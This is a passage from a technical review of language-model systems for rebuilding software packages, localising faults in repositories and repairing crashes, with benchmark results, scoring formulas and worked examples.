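where *G* is the number of tests that the new package passes, *C* the number that the original passes and *F* the number that an empty package passes. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 as 1. Subtracting *F* matters because some tests pass without any of the missing code. The tests of pandera, a library for checking data, are an extreme case: the original passes 1,807 and an empty package passes 1,577. A simple pass rate would give the empty package 87%. With the formula, only the other 230 tests count, so a version that passes 183 of them scores about 0.80.

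A package also scores 0 if the run does not finish or if the tests used code other than the model's. Jin and colleagues added the second rule after 22 packages seemed to pass every test because the tests were importing an installed copy of the original.

In the basic loop, the model gets the raw results of each run, including build errors, failing tests and traces, and decides for itself what to change. The other version adds a diagnosis step between the run and the revision. A model reads the same results and returns a list of the failures, the components they implicate and advice on how to revise them. Its instructions ask for the smallest set of components that the evidence supports. These are the results for GPT-5.6-terra, the strongest of the 13 models tested:

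| Method | Average score | Packages scoring 0 | Cost per package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.217 | 57.1% | $0.86 |
| Raw feedback, up to five rounds | 0.318 | 41.0% | $1.55 |
| Raw feedback, up to eight rounds | 0.344 | – | $2.07 |
| Feedback and diagnosis, up to five rounds | 0.347 | 30.1% | $1.79 |

Running the code and revising it raised the score by 0.101 over a single pass, and diagnosis added another 0.029, so most of the improvement came from the basic loop. Two established coding agents did about as well as the basic loop, so its score is probably not due to a poor set-up. OpenHands scored 0.326 with the same model, and Claude Code scored 0.317 with Claude Sonnet 5.

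The gain from diagnosis is small but does not appear to be due to chance. Jin and colleagues ran both versions three times, and the version with diagnosis scored 0.023 to 0.034 higher each time, while repeated runs of the same version differed by less than 0.006. Diagnosis raised the scores of 162 packages, lowered those of 102 and did not change those of the other 258.

In the eight-round result, three more rounds of raw feedback cost more than diagnosis did but brought the score only to about the same level. This suggests that the benefit of diagnosis does not come simply from the extra spending on each package. The diagnosis step also does not need an especially strong model. In Jin and colleagues' full system, described below, using the small open model GPT-OSS-20B for diagnosis kept 64% of the gain.

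The figure of 0.029 could still understate or overstate how much localisation helps. A model that gets raw feedback also has to find the error before it can change anything, so the experiment may understate the benefit by comparing a separate diagnosis step with localisation that the model does along the way. But the diagnosis also includes advice on what to change, and some of the gain may come from that advice. Testing a version that returned only the names of the faulty components would have shown whether it does.

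### Large packages remain difficult

The loop does much worse on larger packages. Jin and colleagues sorted the packages into five groups, mainly by number of modules:

| Average number of modules | 6 | 19 | 32 | 71 | 119 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw feedback, average of 13 models | 0.393 | 0.236 | 0.146 | 0.086 | 0.038 |
| Raw feedback, GPT-5.6-terra | 0.525 | 0.382 | 0.274 | 0.206 | 0.129 |

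A separate diagnosis step raised GPT-5.6-terra's score by 0.044 on the smallest packages but by only 0.006 on the largest, where there are more files to search. These are single runs on about a hundred packages each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they give no evidence that diagnosis offsets the difficulty of larger packages.

The 214 packages that scored 0 with raw feedback suggest why. In 84, the model had never written some of the modules. Another 61 failed while the tests were loading, because of a bad import or a mismatched interface. In 35, the problem was the environment or an outside library, and only 34 loaded properly but ran out of rounds with the tests still failing. When modules are missing, the model needs to write a lot of new code, and knowing which component caused the latest error does not help much with that.

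Diagnosis reduced the share of packages scoring 0 from 41.0% to 30.1%, a large change compared with the small rise in the average. This is plausibly because diagnosis often got a package to load, but the package then passed only a few tests.

A single shared part can also make a whole package fail. In haystack, a framework with 298 modules, every component must add itself to a central register, and the package will not import if the register is incomplete. The original passes 5,876 tests, but neither the basic loop nor Jin and colleagues' full system produced a version that could be imported, so both scored 0 regardless of the quality of the other modules.

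### Why adapted components helped more than diagnosis

The full system, LEGO, gives the model working code to start from. Jin and colleagues collected 1,424 components from existing software, each typically about 200 lines in two files. Each component comes with a description of its interface, a list of the code it depends on and its own tests. For a new package, LEGO identifies the capabilities needed and looks up two candidate components for each. A language model assigned to each component judges whether the component is suitable and, if so, rewrites it to fit the package. If the rewrite changes something that another component relies on, such as a function's arguments, LEGO passes the new requirement to that component. LEGO then runs the loop with diagnosis.

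LEGO scored 0.513 at a cost of $2.08 per package, almost the same cost as eight rounds of raw feedback. Jin and colleagues built up to this score in steps:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Raw feedback | 0.318 |
| With diagnosis | 0.347 |
| With diagnosis and whole files from other projects, which a model edits | 0.353 |
| With diagnosis and components instead of whole files, which a model edits | 0.409 |
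| LEGO, in which each component's own model adapts it | 0.513 |

Diagnosis accounts for about 15% of the total gain, and the components and their adaptation account for 82%. The components probably contribute more because they provide working code, while a diagnosis only identifies where the code is wrong and the model must still write the fix.

Supplying working code did not by itself raise the score, however. When LEGO copied components into the package unchanged and the model wrote code to call them, the score was 0.343, slightly below that of the loop with diagnosis and no components. This version helped on small packages but hurt on larger ones, where the model had to reconcile more interfaces that it could not change. Letting the model read the components without copying them into the package gave a score of 0.354.

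The information that comes with a component seems to matter more than having a separate model adapt it. Jin and colleagues gave more of this information to the editing model in the version that scored 0.409. The score rose to 0.443 with the component's tests, to 0.482 with the description of its interface and origin, and to 0.504 with the list of dependencies. The remaining difference from LEGO is not statistically significant.

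Some of LEGO's advantage came from components taken from the packages it was rebuilding. When Jin and colleagues excluded these components, the score fell to 0.474, and on the largest packages it fell from 0.338 to 0.221. LEGO scored 0.453 with a new library they built from 640 repositories outside the benchmark. This is the fairest figure for a package that nobody has written before. It is still 0.106 higher than the score for the loop with diagnosis but no components, and that gain is more than three times the gain from diagnosis.

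Borrowed components can also make a package worse. LEGO scored below the basic loop on 84 of the 522 packages. On markdown, a library that converts Markdown text to HTML, the basic loop passed 74 of 111 tests and LEGO passed 9. LEGO chose text-processing components that looked relevant but did not fit the way the library registers its extensions.

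## Finding the file and function to change

Error localisation means identifying the files, functions or lines that must change to remove an error. AutoP2C's `LocalizeError` reads every file before it identifies the faulty one. That is possible with four files, but a SWE-bench repository has about 3,000, far more than a model can read at once. In a large repository, most of the work is therefore deciding which files to read.

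### Starting from the error message

The simplest method is to open the files in the traceback and read outwards from the lines it lists. This is enough in the day-and-night program, because the fault is one line above a call in the traceback. If the fault had been in data.py, the model would also have had to follow an import.

Coding agents already work roughly this way. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, read 40 repair attempts in which an agent started with only a bug report or a failing test. In 30, the agent first searched the code for a name it had been given. In seven, it went straight to a file the report pointed to, and in three, it guessed a class name from the test's name. In 13 of the 40, the agent revised its guess about the location after reading more code.

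This is usually enough to reach the right file. In 99.0% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna opened at least one file that the developers' fix had changed, after an average of 1.6 steps. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so in 96.6%, after an average of 4.9 steps. But opening a file is much easier than deciding to change it. Memorization may also have raised these figures, since OpenAI found that frontier models could reproduce some of this benchmark's fixes.

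### Narrowing from files to functions to lines

Agentless is a repair system that follows a fixed sequence of steps, so the model doesn't choose what to do next. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein et al., 2026) describes how it narrows the search. The model first receives the issue and the names of all the files, arranged by folder, and picks the suspicious files. A separate search adds files whose text resembles the issue. The model then picks classes and functions within those files, and finally the lines to edit.

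The Agentless method is inexpensive to run, but if an early step drops the right file, no later step can recover it. *BLAgent* (2026) combined a better file search with the rest of the Agentless steps, which kept only the top three files and then the top three functions. The most common failure, at 44.6%, was in choosing the function, sometimes even when the search had found the right file.

The choice of file also depends heavily on what the files are called. Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, trained two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, to rank 100 candidate files for each issue. One saw each file's path and its first 50 lines, and the other saw only the path. They then replaced every path with a meaningless code:

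| Version of the model | Right file ranked first, real paths | Right file ranked first, meaningless paths |
|---|---|---|
| Sees path and code | 57.0% | 39.7% |
| Sees path only | 55.7% | 0.3% |

When the paths were real, including the code made almost no difference. In another test, Chen and colleagues took cases where a model had ranked the right file first and swapped that file's path with the path of a randomly chosen candidate. The model then ranked the random file first 63.4% of the time, although its code was unrelated to the issue. Training the model on examples with shuffled paths reduced this to 1.1%.

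Using file names is reasonable, since developers choose them to describe the contents. When Chen and colleagues replaced the names with older ones from the project's history, accuracy fell by only 3.5 percentage points. But a method that chooses files by name before reading any code has little other information if the names are meaningless. Agentless did very badly with meaningless paths, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol, which could search and open whole files, did about as well as before.

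### Searching by name and following calls

AutoCodeRover gives the model search commands that return a class, a method or a piece of code by name. The model starts with names from the issue, then searches for new names it finds in the results. In the day-and-night program, a search for `loss` would return the function in model.py. A search for code that calls `loss` would then return code from train.py and evaluate.py that contains the name `load_batch`, and a search for that name would show that `load_batch` returns a dictionary. If a user describes only a symptom, in words that don't appear in the code, the model has to guess its first search term.

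Other systems turn the repository into a graph, in which the files, classes and functions are points and the imports and calls between them are links. For the day-and-night program, the calls are:

```
train.py     ->  load_batch (data.py)
train.py     ->  loss (model.py)
evaluate.py  ->  load_batch (data.py)
evaluate.py  ->  loss (model.py)
```

A model that starts at the crash site in `loss` can follow one link back to the two files that call it, then one link forward to `load_batch`. The bad value came from data.py and caused the crash in model.py, but the two files aren't directly linked, so a search limited to the crash site's immediate neighbours would miss data.py.

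Shi and colleagues summarise how several such systems search. LocAgent builds a graph of the whole repository and lets an agent move through it. CoSIL first explores the links between files, then the calls between functions, and discards branches that look unrelated. OrcaLoca keeps a queue of possible next searches, ordered by priority. GraphLocator tries to connect a reported symptom to its cause by splitting the issue into smaller problems, arranging them by what causes what, and linking each one to code.

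These systems need a parser for the code's language, usually Python. *CodeScout* (Sutawika, Soni and colleagues, 2026) notes that LocAgent and OrcaLoca must also index the repository in advance, while CoSIL builds its graph as it searches.

### Ranking lines by test results

All these methods can work from the text of the code alone. Statistical ranking, or spectrum-based fault localisation, uses test runs instead. A tool records which lines each test executes, and lines that run mostly in failing tests get a high score. One widely used score is the Ochiai formula:

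score = *ef* / √((*ef* + *nf*)(*ef* + *ep*))

For a given line, *ef* is the number of failing tests that execute it, *nf* is the number of failing tests that do not, and *ep* is the number of passing tests that execute it. A line scores 1 if every failing test and no passing test executes it, and 0 if no failing test executes it.

The day-and-night program has one failing test, for train.py, and one passing test, for evaluate.py. The scores are:

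| Code | *ef* | *nf* | *ep* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train.py, line 5 (the unpacking) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| train.py, lines 2, 3 and 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| data.py, `load_batch` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| model.py, line 3 (the crash site) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| model.py, line 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| evaluate.py | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The ranking does better here than the traceback because it puts the fault above the crash site. Line 3 of model.py scores 1/√2, or about 0.71, because evaluate.py runs the same line without an error. This result depends on the passing test, without which line 3 would also score 1.00.

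But the ranking does not separate line 5 of train.py from line 6 or from the two imports. More tests would not help, because any run of train.py that reaches line 6 has already executed the other three lines. Smytzek and colleagues illustrate a related limit with a function that should return the middle of three numbers. The most suspicious line returns *y*, which is wrong when *y* is smaller than *x* and right when the two are equal. A passing test also executes that line, and the score does not show when the line is wrong.

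Language models can use these rankings as a starting point. *Automated Repair of C Programs Using Large Language Models* (Farzandway and Ghassemi, 2025) describes a repair loop that gives the model every line scoring above 0.5, along with the test results and a history of earlier attempts. In the day-and-night program, those lines would include `load_batch` and the crash site, which both score 0.71. If three passing tests ran through `load_batch` instead of one, its score would fall to exactly 0.5 and it would drop off the list. The loop repaired 44.9% of 3,902 faulty C programs, 3.6 percentage points more than the best earlier method in the comparison, though the ranking was only one of several additions.

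### Narrowing by experiment

A statistical ranking shows only that a line and a failure tend to occur together. Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller introduced in 1999, looks for causes by experiment. It starts with something that produces a failure, such as a long input or a list of recent code changes. It removes part of that input or list, runs the program again, and keeps the smaller version if the failure still occurs. It stops when removing any one remaining item would make the failure disappear. If one change out of 64 is responsible, halving the list each time finds it in about six runs. The `git bisect` command searches a project's past versions in a similar way.

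Delta debugging can find the cause of an error in one place when the repair belongs in another. Suppose a developer changed `load_batch` in data.py to return a dictionary instead of a pair, and updated evaluate.py but forgot train.py. Delta debugging would single out the change to data.py, because undoing that change alone makes train.py run again. But undoing it would also break evaluate.py, so the better repair is still to line 5 of train.py, which nobody had touched.

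The method also needs a version or an input that works. If a whole program that a model has just written crashes on its first run, there may be no earlier version to compare it with.

### What counts as finding the error

To score a localisation method, researchers usually take the places that the developers' own fix changed as the right answer. Suppose the developers of the day-and-night program had decided that `load_batch` should return a tuple, and had changed evaluate.py to match. The right files would then be data.py and evaluate.py. A system that answered "data.py, model.py and train.py" would get these scores:

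| Measure | What it asks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct file | Is any right file in the answer? | 1 |
| Recall | What share of the right files is in the answer? | 0.50 |
| All locations found | Is every right file in the answer? | 0 |
| Precision | What share of the answer is right? | 0.33 |
| F1 | Twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum | 0.40 |

The first measure counts this as a complete success, but a patch that changed data.py and left evaluate.py alone would break evaluate.py.

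The first three measures always agree when only one file has to change, which is the case for most tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization*, Fattha, Chua and colleagues (2026) found that 14% of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified change more than one file, compared with 86% in SWE-bench Pro.

A system's score on the first measure, finding at least one right file, can rise when more files have to change, even though the errors are harder to repair. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of finding each right file, independently of the others. If one file has to change, it scores 70% on both the first measure and the third, which requires finding every right file. If three files have to change, it scores 97% on the first measure but only 34% on the third.

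The choice of measure can also change which method looks best. Shi and colleagues ran three of the graph and search systems on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 500, in which each system's list of locations met the condition:

| System | At least one right location | Every right location | No wrong locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSIL | 419 | 318 | 1 |
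| OrcaLoca | 394 | 282 | 196 |
| LocAgent | 376 | 314 | 8 |

CoSIL finds the most code that needs to change, but nearly every list it returns also includes code that does not. OrcaLoca misses more but is far more precise. Sutawika and colleagues argue that precision matters more, because an agent can find a missing file with a few more searches, while irrelevant code in its context distracts it. However, Shi and colleagues found that giving an agent either kind of list did not reliably increase the number of bugs it fixed.

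All five measures count only the developers' fix as correct. In the tuple example, a system that named train.py would score 0 on all five, although changing line 5 to read by key would have repaired the program. Shi and colleagues found that successful repairs sometimes change code that the reference fix leaves unchanged.

### Training a model to search

A measure can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Researchers have trained several models to search code this way, with quite different tools. According to *A^2Agent* (2026), RepoSearcher can list the folders and look up classes, functions and methods by name. RepoNavigator has a single tool, which jumps from a name to its definition. CodeScout has only a terminal, where it can run ordinary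 search commands.

Sutawika and colleagues trained CodeScout on issues for which they already had the developers' fixes. During training, the largest version, with 14 billion parameters, searches the code four times for each issue, and each search ends with a list of files, classes and functions. (The paper calls the middle level "modules", which are roughly classes.) The reward is the sum of the F1 scores at the three levels, so it ranges from 0 to 3. Training then subtracts the average of the four rewards from each one. For example, rewards of 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 2.5 have an average of 1.5, so they become −1.0, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.0. The model becomes less likely to repeat the first two searches and more likely to repeat the others.

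The first attempts to train this version failed because the model kept using up its turns without giving an answer. Sutawika and colleagues fixed this with an extra reward for finishing on exactly the last permitted turn. Training raised the file-level F1 on SWE-bench Verified from 43.1% to 68.6% and the function-level F1 from 16.1% to 40.3%. By the end of training, the model used only two commands, one that searches for text and one that prints part of a file.

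How good RepoSearcher looks also depends on the metric. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its file recall was 89.2% but its F1 was only 32.3%, mainly because it returns a fixed number of files, typically five. If only one file is right, the precision of a five-file list cannot exceed 20%. CodeScout, by contrast, chooses how many files to return.

Larger general-purpose models do better than CodeScout without any such training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the same terminal, reached 82.0% for files and 61.8% for functions. When it had RepoNavigator's jump tool instead, its function-level score was only 43.6%. (Sonnet 4.5 also scored below 1% until Sutawika and colleagues added a reminder to submit an answer before the last turn.)

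Elaborate tools also seem to add little for smaller general-purpose models. Fattha and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 105 issues from three Python projects, whose fixes each changed several files. Its F1 was 0.199 without access to the repository and 0.695 when it could explore the repository over many turns in a plain agent loop. The best of four published localisation systems, which included Agentless, CoSIL and LocAgent, reached 0.586 with the same model. OpenAI's Codex, with a larger model, reached 0.751. Every method tended to miss documentation and files that the fix had to create, both of which are hard to find by following calls.

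### Several errors in one file

In *RepoDebug*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested localisation separately from repair and varied the number of errors. They took code from GitHub projects created since 2022 and inserted errors by parsing each file and altering selected parts, such as the name of a function in a call. The test set has 5,438 cases in eight languages. The 22 kinds of error fall into four groups: syntax errors, such as a missing bracket; reference errors, such as a wrong import or argument; logic errors, such as a reversed condition; and combinations of two to four errors.

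The model gets one file and a list of possible kinds of error. It has to identify the kind of error, give the line numbers and correct the lines. Although the benchmark is described as repository-level, the model gets no other files and no error message, so the task is unlike debugging a program that has just crashed.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was the strongest of the ten models overall. These are its results by number of errors. The middle column is a calculation of how often it would find at least one error if it found each one independently 11% of the time, its rate for files with a single error:

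| Errors in the file | At least one found | At least one found, calculated | All found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 18.6% | 20.8% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 24.8% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 28.7% | 37.3% | 0.0% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that additional errors bring out the model's ability to locate one of them. The calculation supports the simpler explanation that a file with four errors gives the model four chances to be right. The actual figures rise more slowly than the calculated ones, so the model was probably slightly worse at finding each error when others were nearby. Neither measure penalises wrong guesses, and the models often reported errors that did not exist.

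Claude 3.5 Sonnet located 11.2% of syntax errors, 11.7% of reference errors and 6.9% of logic errors. These figures are surprisingly low, especially for syntax errors, since the model correctly named the kind of error in 54.2% of those cases. Miscounting lines may be part of the problem, because the prompt asks for line numbers but does not appear to print them beside the code. In one case, GPT-4o named the right kind of error and suggested a fix, but gave line 485 for an error on line 270.

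The results by language, again for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fit this explanation:

| Language | Average lines per file | At least one error found | All errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 76 | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| Ruby | 83 | 16.4% | 11.2% |
| Java | 108 | 16.6% | 11.0% |
| Go | 160 | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| JavaScript | 188 | 18.7% | 15.0% |
| Rust | 355 | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Python | 412 | 8.2% | 6.4% |
| C | 517 | 5.0% | 4.4% |

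File length predicts the differences between languages better than the causes Liu and colleagues propose, which are the complexity of languages such as C and Rust and how much of each language the models saw in training. Go and JavaScript are the main exceptions. The model did about as badly on Python as on Rust, although Python is widely used and not especially strict. The C and C# results come from only two files each, so they are weak evidence about those languages in general.

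### Accuracy falls as the unit shrinks

Newer systems do much better than these models, but all of them find files more reliably than functions:

| System | Benchmark and measure | Files | Classes | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *XAgent* | SWE-bench Lite, F1 | 86.6% | – | 72.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a terminal | SWE-bench Verified, F1 | 82.0% | 67.2% | 61.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a terminal | SWE-bench Pro (Python tasks), F1 | 64.8% | 48.5% | 42.3% |
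| CodeScout, 14 billion parameters | SWE-bench Verified, F1 | 68.6% | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| *IssueExec* with GPT-4o | SWE-bench Lite, recall of first choice | 70.1% | 58.4% | 41.1% |

SWE-bench Lite is a 300-task subset of the original benchmark. *XAgent* (2026) uses information from running the program to guide its search. *IssueExec* (2026) looks for tests related to the issue, then uses them to find the code. GPT-4o dates from 2024, which probably explains part of the gap between the two systems. The two rows for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are easier to compare because only the benchmark changes. Scores on SWE-bench Pro are 17 to 20 points lower at every level, probably in part because most of its fixes involve several files.

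Some decline is inevitable, since a file can contain dozens of functions and a system that picks the wrong file cannot pick the right function. But systems also pick the wrong function in the right file. Chen and colleagues tested models that were given function names and a short summary of each file, but not the functions' code. These models often missed the function that needed changing even when it was among the candidates. Giving a model the complete files changed the results substantially, so part of the drop occurs because some methods provide so little code at this step.

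Current models can easily find the exact line containing a mistake when there is little code to search. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, put 610 single-line mistakes into solutions to programming puzzles. The models received the code with numbered lines and a precise description of what the program should do. Even without running anything, they picked the right line in 98.2% to 99.9% of cases. The original solutions were typically only 8 to 19 lines long, depending on puzzle difficulty.

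The closest comparable result for whole projects comes from *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.5 on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs. The model had to identify the groups of lines that the developers' fix changed. With five guesses, it found at least one group for 88.4% of the bugs and every group for 72.1%.

Line-level scores also depend on how close a guess has to be, because two equally good repairs can change different lines. *BLAgent* counts an edit as correctly placed if it is in the right file and within five lines of the developers' edit. By that rule, an edit to any line of train.py would count as finding the fault on line 5.

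## When the program crashes in one place and is wrong in another

A repair system can find the right file without identifying the bug in it. To identify the bug, a model has to work out how it led to the crash, and the error output often omits most of the steps in between.

### How a wrong value disappears from the traceback

In the day-and-night program, the traceback at least includes train.py, the file with the fault. A small change would remove that clue. Suppose the developer had put the faulty line into a function of its own, in a new file:

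```python
# prepare.py
from data import load_batch

def get_arrays():
    x, y = load_batch()
    return x, y
```

If train.py gets `x` and `y` from `get_arrays`, it still crashes in model.py, because `get_arrays` returns the strings "x" and "y" instead of two arrays. `get_arrays` has already returned when the crash happens, so the traceback lists only train.py and model.py, which are now both correct, and omits the file that contains the faulty function.

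A function can also store a wrong value in an object, a global variable or a file, and other code may not read that value until much later. In a real project, this could happen in many places. In *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 265 crashes from 18 Python projects and ran the same tests on the corrected code. The median run went through 37 files and 130 functions, and a traceback would normally list only a few of them.

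### Repairs that only remove the crash

A model that sees only the error message tends to repair the place where the program stopped. Wu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *DebugRepair*, give an example from Defects4J, the collection of real Java bugs. The bug, Chart-24, is in a method that turns a number into a shade of grey. In simplified form, the method does this:

```
v = value, limited to the range from lower to upper
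g = 255 * (value - lower) / (upper - lower)
return Color(g, g, g)
```

The second line should use `v`, but it uses the original `value`. If the range is 0 to 1 and `value` is −0.5, `g` comes out as −127, and the program crashes on the third line because a colour component can't be negative. Working from the error message, a model adds a limit on `g` just before the crash and leaves the wrong variable in the second line.

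Printing the values shows that `value` is −0.5, `v` is 0.0 and `g` is −127. Since `v` is within the range, the negative `g` cannot have come from it.

Wu, Pei and colleagues count the extra limit as an incorrect repair, but it may be fairly harmless. If the patch limits `g` to 0–255, it produces the same colours as the correct repair, because applying the limit before or after the scaling gives the same result. The type check in model.py was much worse, since it replaced the real loss with 0.0.

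Another example, Lang-6, shows more clearly why the printed values matter. A loop looks up characters in a piece of text by position. It should use the loop counter `pt`, but it uses `pos`, which grows faster and eventually passes the end of the text. Working from the error message, a model added a check that `pos` was within bounds, which left the lookup wrong. Another repair system changed `pos` to `pos + 1`. The printed values showed that `pos` had already reached 2 when `pt` was only 1, and the model then replaced `pos` with `pt`. None of the seven other methods based on language models repaired this bug.

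### Predicting values without running the code

A model could work out these values by reading the code. Daxerer and colleagues found that models could locate mistakes almost perfectly this way, but the programs were typically 8 to 19 lines long. In large projects, models are much worse at predicting what happens when code runs.

*Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduced SWE-FLUX, a benchmark of 480 questions about 12 Python projects of 70,000 to 760,000 lines of code each. A typical question is which lines of a function a given test executes, in order, or what value a variable has at a certain point in the test. The correct answers come from recordings of real runs. The best of five models answered 37.7% of the questions correctly.

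The models did comparatively well on behaviour within a single function and badly on execution that passed through several. The hardest questions were about dataflow, meaning which assignment supplied the value that a later line used. The best model got about 6% of these right. A model needs to follow dataflow to trace the text "x" from model.py back to line 5 of train.py.

The 6% figure probably understates how well models debug, because many of the dataflow questions ask for every such link in a function, whereas a repair may depend on only one. But Taherkhani and colleagues read all 299 wrong answers from the strongest model and judged that 93% were real misunderstandings rather than formatting mistakes or small numerical errors. The model often included code that did not run, left out less obvious paths or miscalculated values.

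### Printing the values

Programmers often add print statements to see what a program is doing, and several repair systems now have a language model do the same.

DebugRepair first has the model try to repair the program from the error message alone. If that fails, the model chooses the variables that seem most informative and adds print statements around them. Ordinary code then checks that the model has changed nothing else and that the new version compiles. If the model fails this check ten times, a fixed set of rules adds print statements for every assignment, condition and return value. The model can try up to three times to repair the program using the printed values, and then starts again with new print statements.

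DebugRepair also shortens the failing test to the statements that lead to the failure, so the output contains less irrelevant material. With GPT-3.5, it correctly repaired 224 of 483 bugs in Defects4J. It repaired 165 without the print statements and 164 without the shortening. The second drop is surprisingly large, given that the shortening removed only 18.6% of the printed output.

Print statements are especially useful when a program gives a wrong result without crashing. In *From Guessing to Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a bug in which a method should skip 10 bytes of a file but skips none. The test output shows only that the result was 0 instead of 10. A model that couldn't see the runtime values blamed a subtraction inside the method's loop, but the program had left the loop before reaching it. Their system, TraceRepair, has a model add statements that record important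 variables. These showed that the first attempt to skip had returned 0 and ended the loop. The correct repair was to read the remaining bytes when skipping fails.

In TraceRepair, several copies of the model then propose repairs and criticise each other's proposals, using the recorded values as evidence. *TraceCoder* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the work among three agents. The first adds the print statements, the second looks for the cause of the failure in the output, and the third changes the code. The second agent also suggests where to print next if the repair fails.

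All three studies repeated their tests without the recorded values:

| System and model | Task | Without values | With values |
|---|---|---|---|
| DebugRepair, GPT-3.5 | Java bugs in Defects4J | 165 repaired | 224 repaired |
| TraceRepair, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Java bugs in an older version of Defects4J | 154 repaired | 177 repaired |
| TraceCoder, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Writing Python functions | 78.5% solved | 89.0% solved |

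The printed values increased the number of successes by 13% to 36%. Newer models may also benefit, but the evidence for them is less direct. GPT-5.5 repaired 269 of the 483 Defects4J bugs by itself and 359 with DebugRepair. Without DebugRepair, the model got no feedback on its failed attempts, so some of the improvement probably came from the feedback rather than the printed values.

None of the three systems in these experiments had to do the hardest part of the problem either, which is to discover that the fault is in a function missing from the traceback, like `get_arrays`. Wu, Pei and colleagues always told the model which function was faulty, TraceRepair was given the faulty method, and TraceCoder worked on single functions and classes. TraceRepair also keeps only the last 2,000 bytes of a long record, on the assumption that the best evidence comes just before the failure. This is a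 reasonable way to limit the input, but it could remove the evidence when a wrong value arises early.

The main tests of DebugRepair and TraceRepair gave the model the exact faulty line. When Wu, Pei and colleagues replaced that line with the top guess from a statistical ranking, DebugRepair with GPT-3.5 fixed 27% fewer bugs. When Wu, Wu and colleagues gave TraceRepair only the faulty method, it fixed 11% fewer with GPT-3.5 and 3% fewer with DeepSeek-V3.2. A wrong line may well be worse than no line, but this is only weak evidence because the systems and the sets of bugs differ.

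### Pausing the program at the crash

Another way to see the values is to pause the program when it crashes. Tan and colleagues turned their 265 crashes into HealBench, a benchmark that does this. When a program raises an exception, HealBench pauses it and gives an agent the error, the traceback and the local variables. The agent can read the project's files and run short pieces of code in the paused program to inspect other values. It then submits code that changes the running program, which continues from there.

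This is called runtime healing. It can save a long computation or keep a server running, but it does not change the source files, so if an agent healed train.py, the next run would crash again.

Suppose train.py has paused at line 3 of model.py. The agent sees that `x` is a string, finds `load_batch` in the project and replaces `x` with the correct array, already divided by 255. HealBench then continues after the failed statement without retrying it. The program crashes on the next line because `y` is still the string "y". Repeated crashes of this kind are common in HealBench. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the median number of recorded crashes per run was between 4 and 7, depending on the agent.

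The best combination, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6-Terra, got the program to finish in 38.1% of cases and to pass the test in 28.7%, so about a quarter of the programs that finished still gave a wrong result. With the same model, Healer, an earlier system that could not search the project or inspect further values, got 29.4% to finish and only 17.0% to pass. The two systems differ in other ways too, but the result is consistent with extra information helping a model find the right change and not merely one that stops the crash.

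A change can pass the test and still be unsafe. In one case, an agent handled a damaged image by turning on a global option that allows incomplete images. The program continued, but the option also disabled some later checks on other images.

Like a traceback, a paused program doesn't show functions that have already returned, and their local variables are usually gone. In the version with prepare.py, the agent could see that `x` is wrong, but it would have to read the code or call `get_arrays` again to find out why.

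### Comparing failing runs with passing ones

Comparing a failing run with a working one can show where the error first occurred. In the original day-and-night program, train.py and evaluate.py both call `load_batch` and receive the same dictionary. Both then call `loss`, but `x` is a string in train.py and an array in evaluate.py. The error must occur between the two calls, and the only step there is the unpacking on line 5 of train.py. The Ochiai ranking could not distinguish that line from the three others that only train.py runs.

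Smytzek and colleagues automated this kind of comparison in FORECAST, a tool they published in November 2026. It needs at least one failing test and some passing tests that run the same code. Without using a language model, FORECAST records what happens in each run, including which conditions are true, how values compare, where the program sets and uses each variable, and which functions call which.

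FORECAST then merges the runs into a tree of function calls. Each point in the tree stands for a function together with the calls that led to it, so a function that the program reaches in two different ways has two points. At every point that both failing and passing runs reach, FORECAST looks for the feature, or combination of features, that best separates them. The score is a standard measure of correlation:

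score = (*tp* × *tn* − *fp* × *fn*) / √((*tp* + *fp*)(*tp* + *fn*)(*tn* + *fp*)(*tn* + *fn*))

Here *tp* and *fn* are the numbers of failing observations with and without the feature, and *fp* and *tn* are the same counts for passing observations. A run contributes at most two observations at each point, from its first and latest calls, so that a function called thousands of times does not dominate. A feature that appears in every failing observation and no passing one scores 1. If a feature appears in one of two failing observations and none of three passing ones, it scores 3/√24, about 0.61.

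FORECAST also adds any call that only failing runs make. It normally discards everything that scores below 0.6, removes repetitions and keeps at most ten items, in the order they occur. The result is a cause chain, a list of the points where a failing run departs from passing runs. FORECAST adds this list to the bug report that a repair agent receives, without changing the agent.

Smytzek and colleagues illustrate this with a small calculator that adds when it should subtract, so that 2 − 3 gives 5. The chain has four items:

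1. The operator inside a pair of brackets is not a plus sign (0.61).
2. The function that reads the brackets returns a result (0.61).
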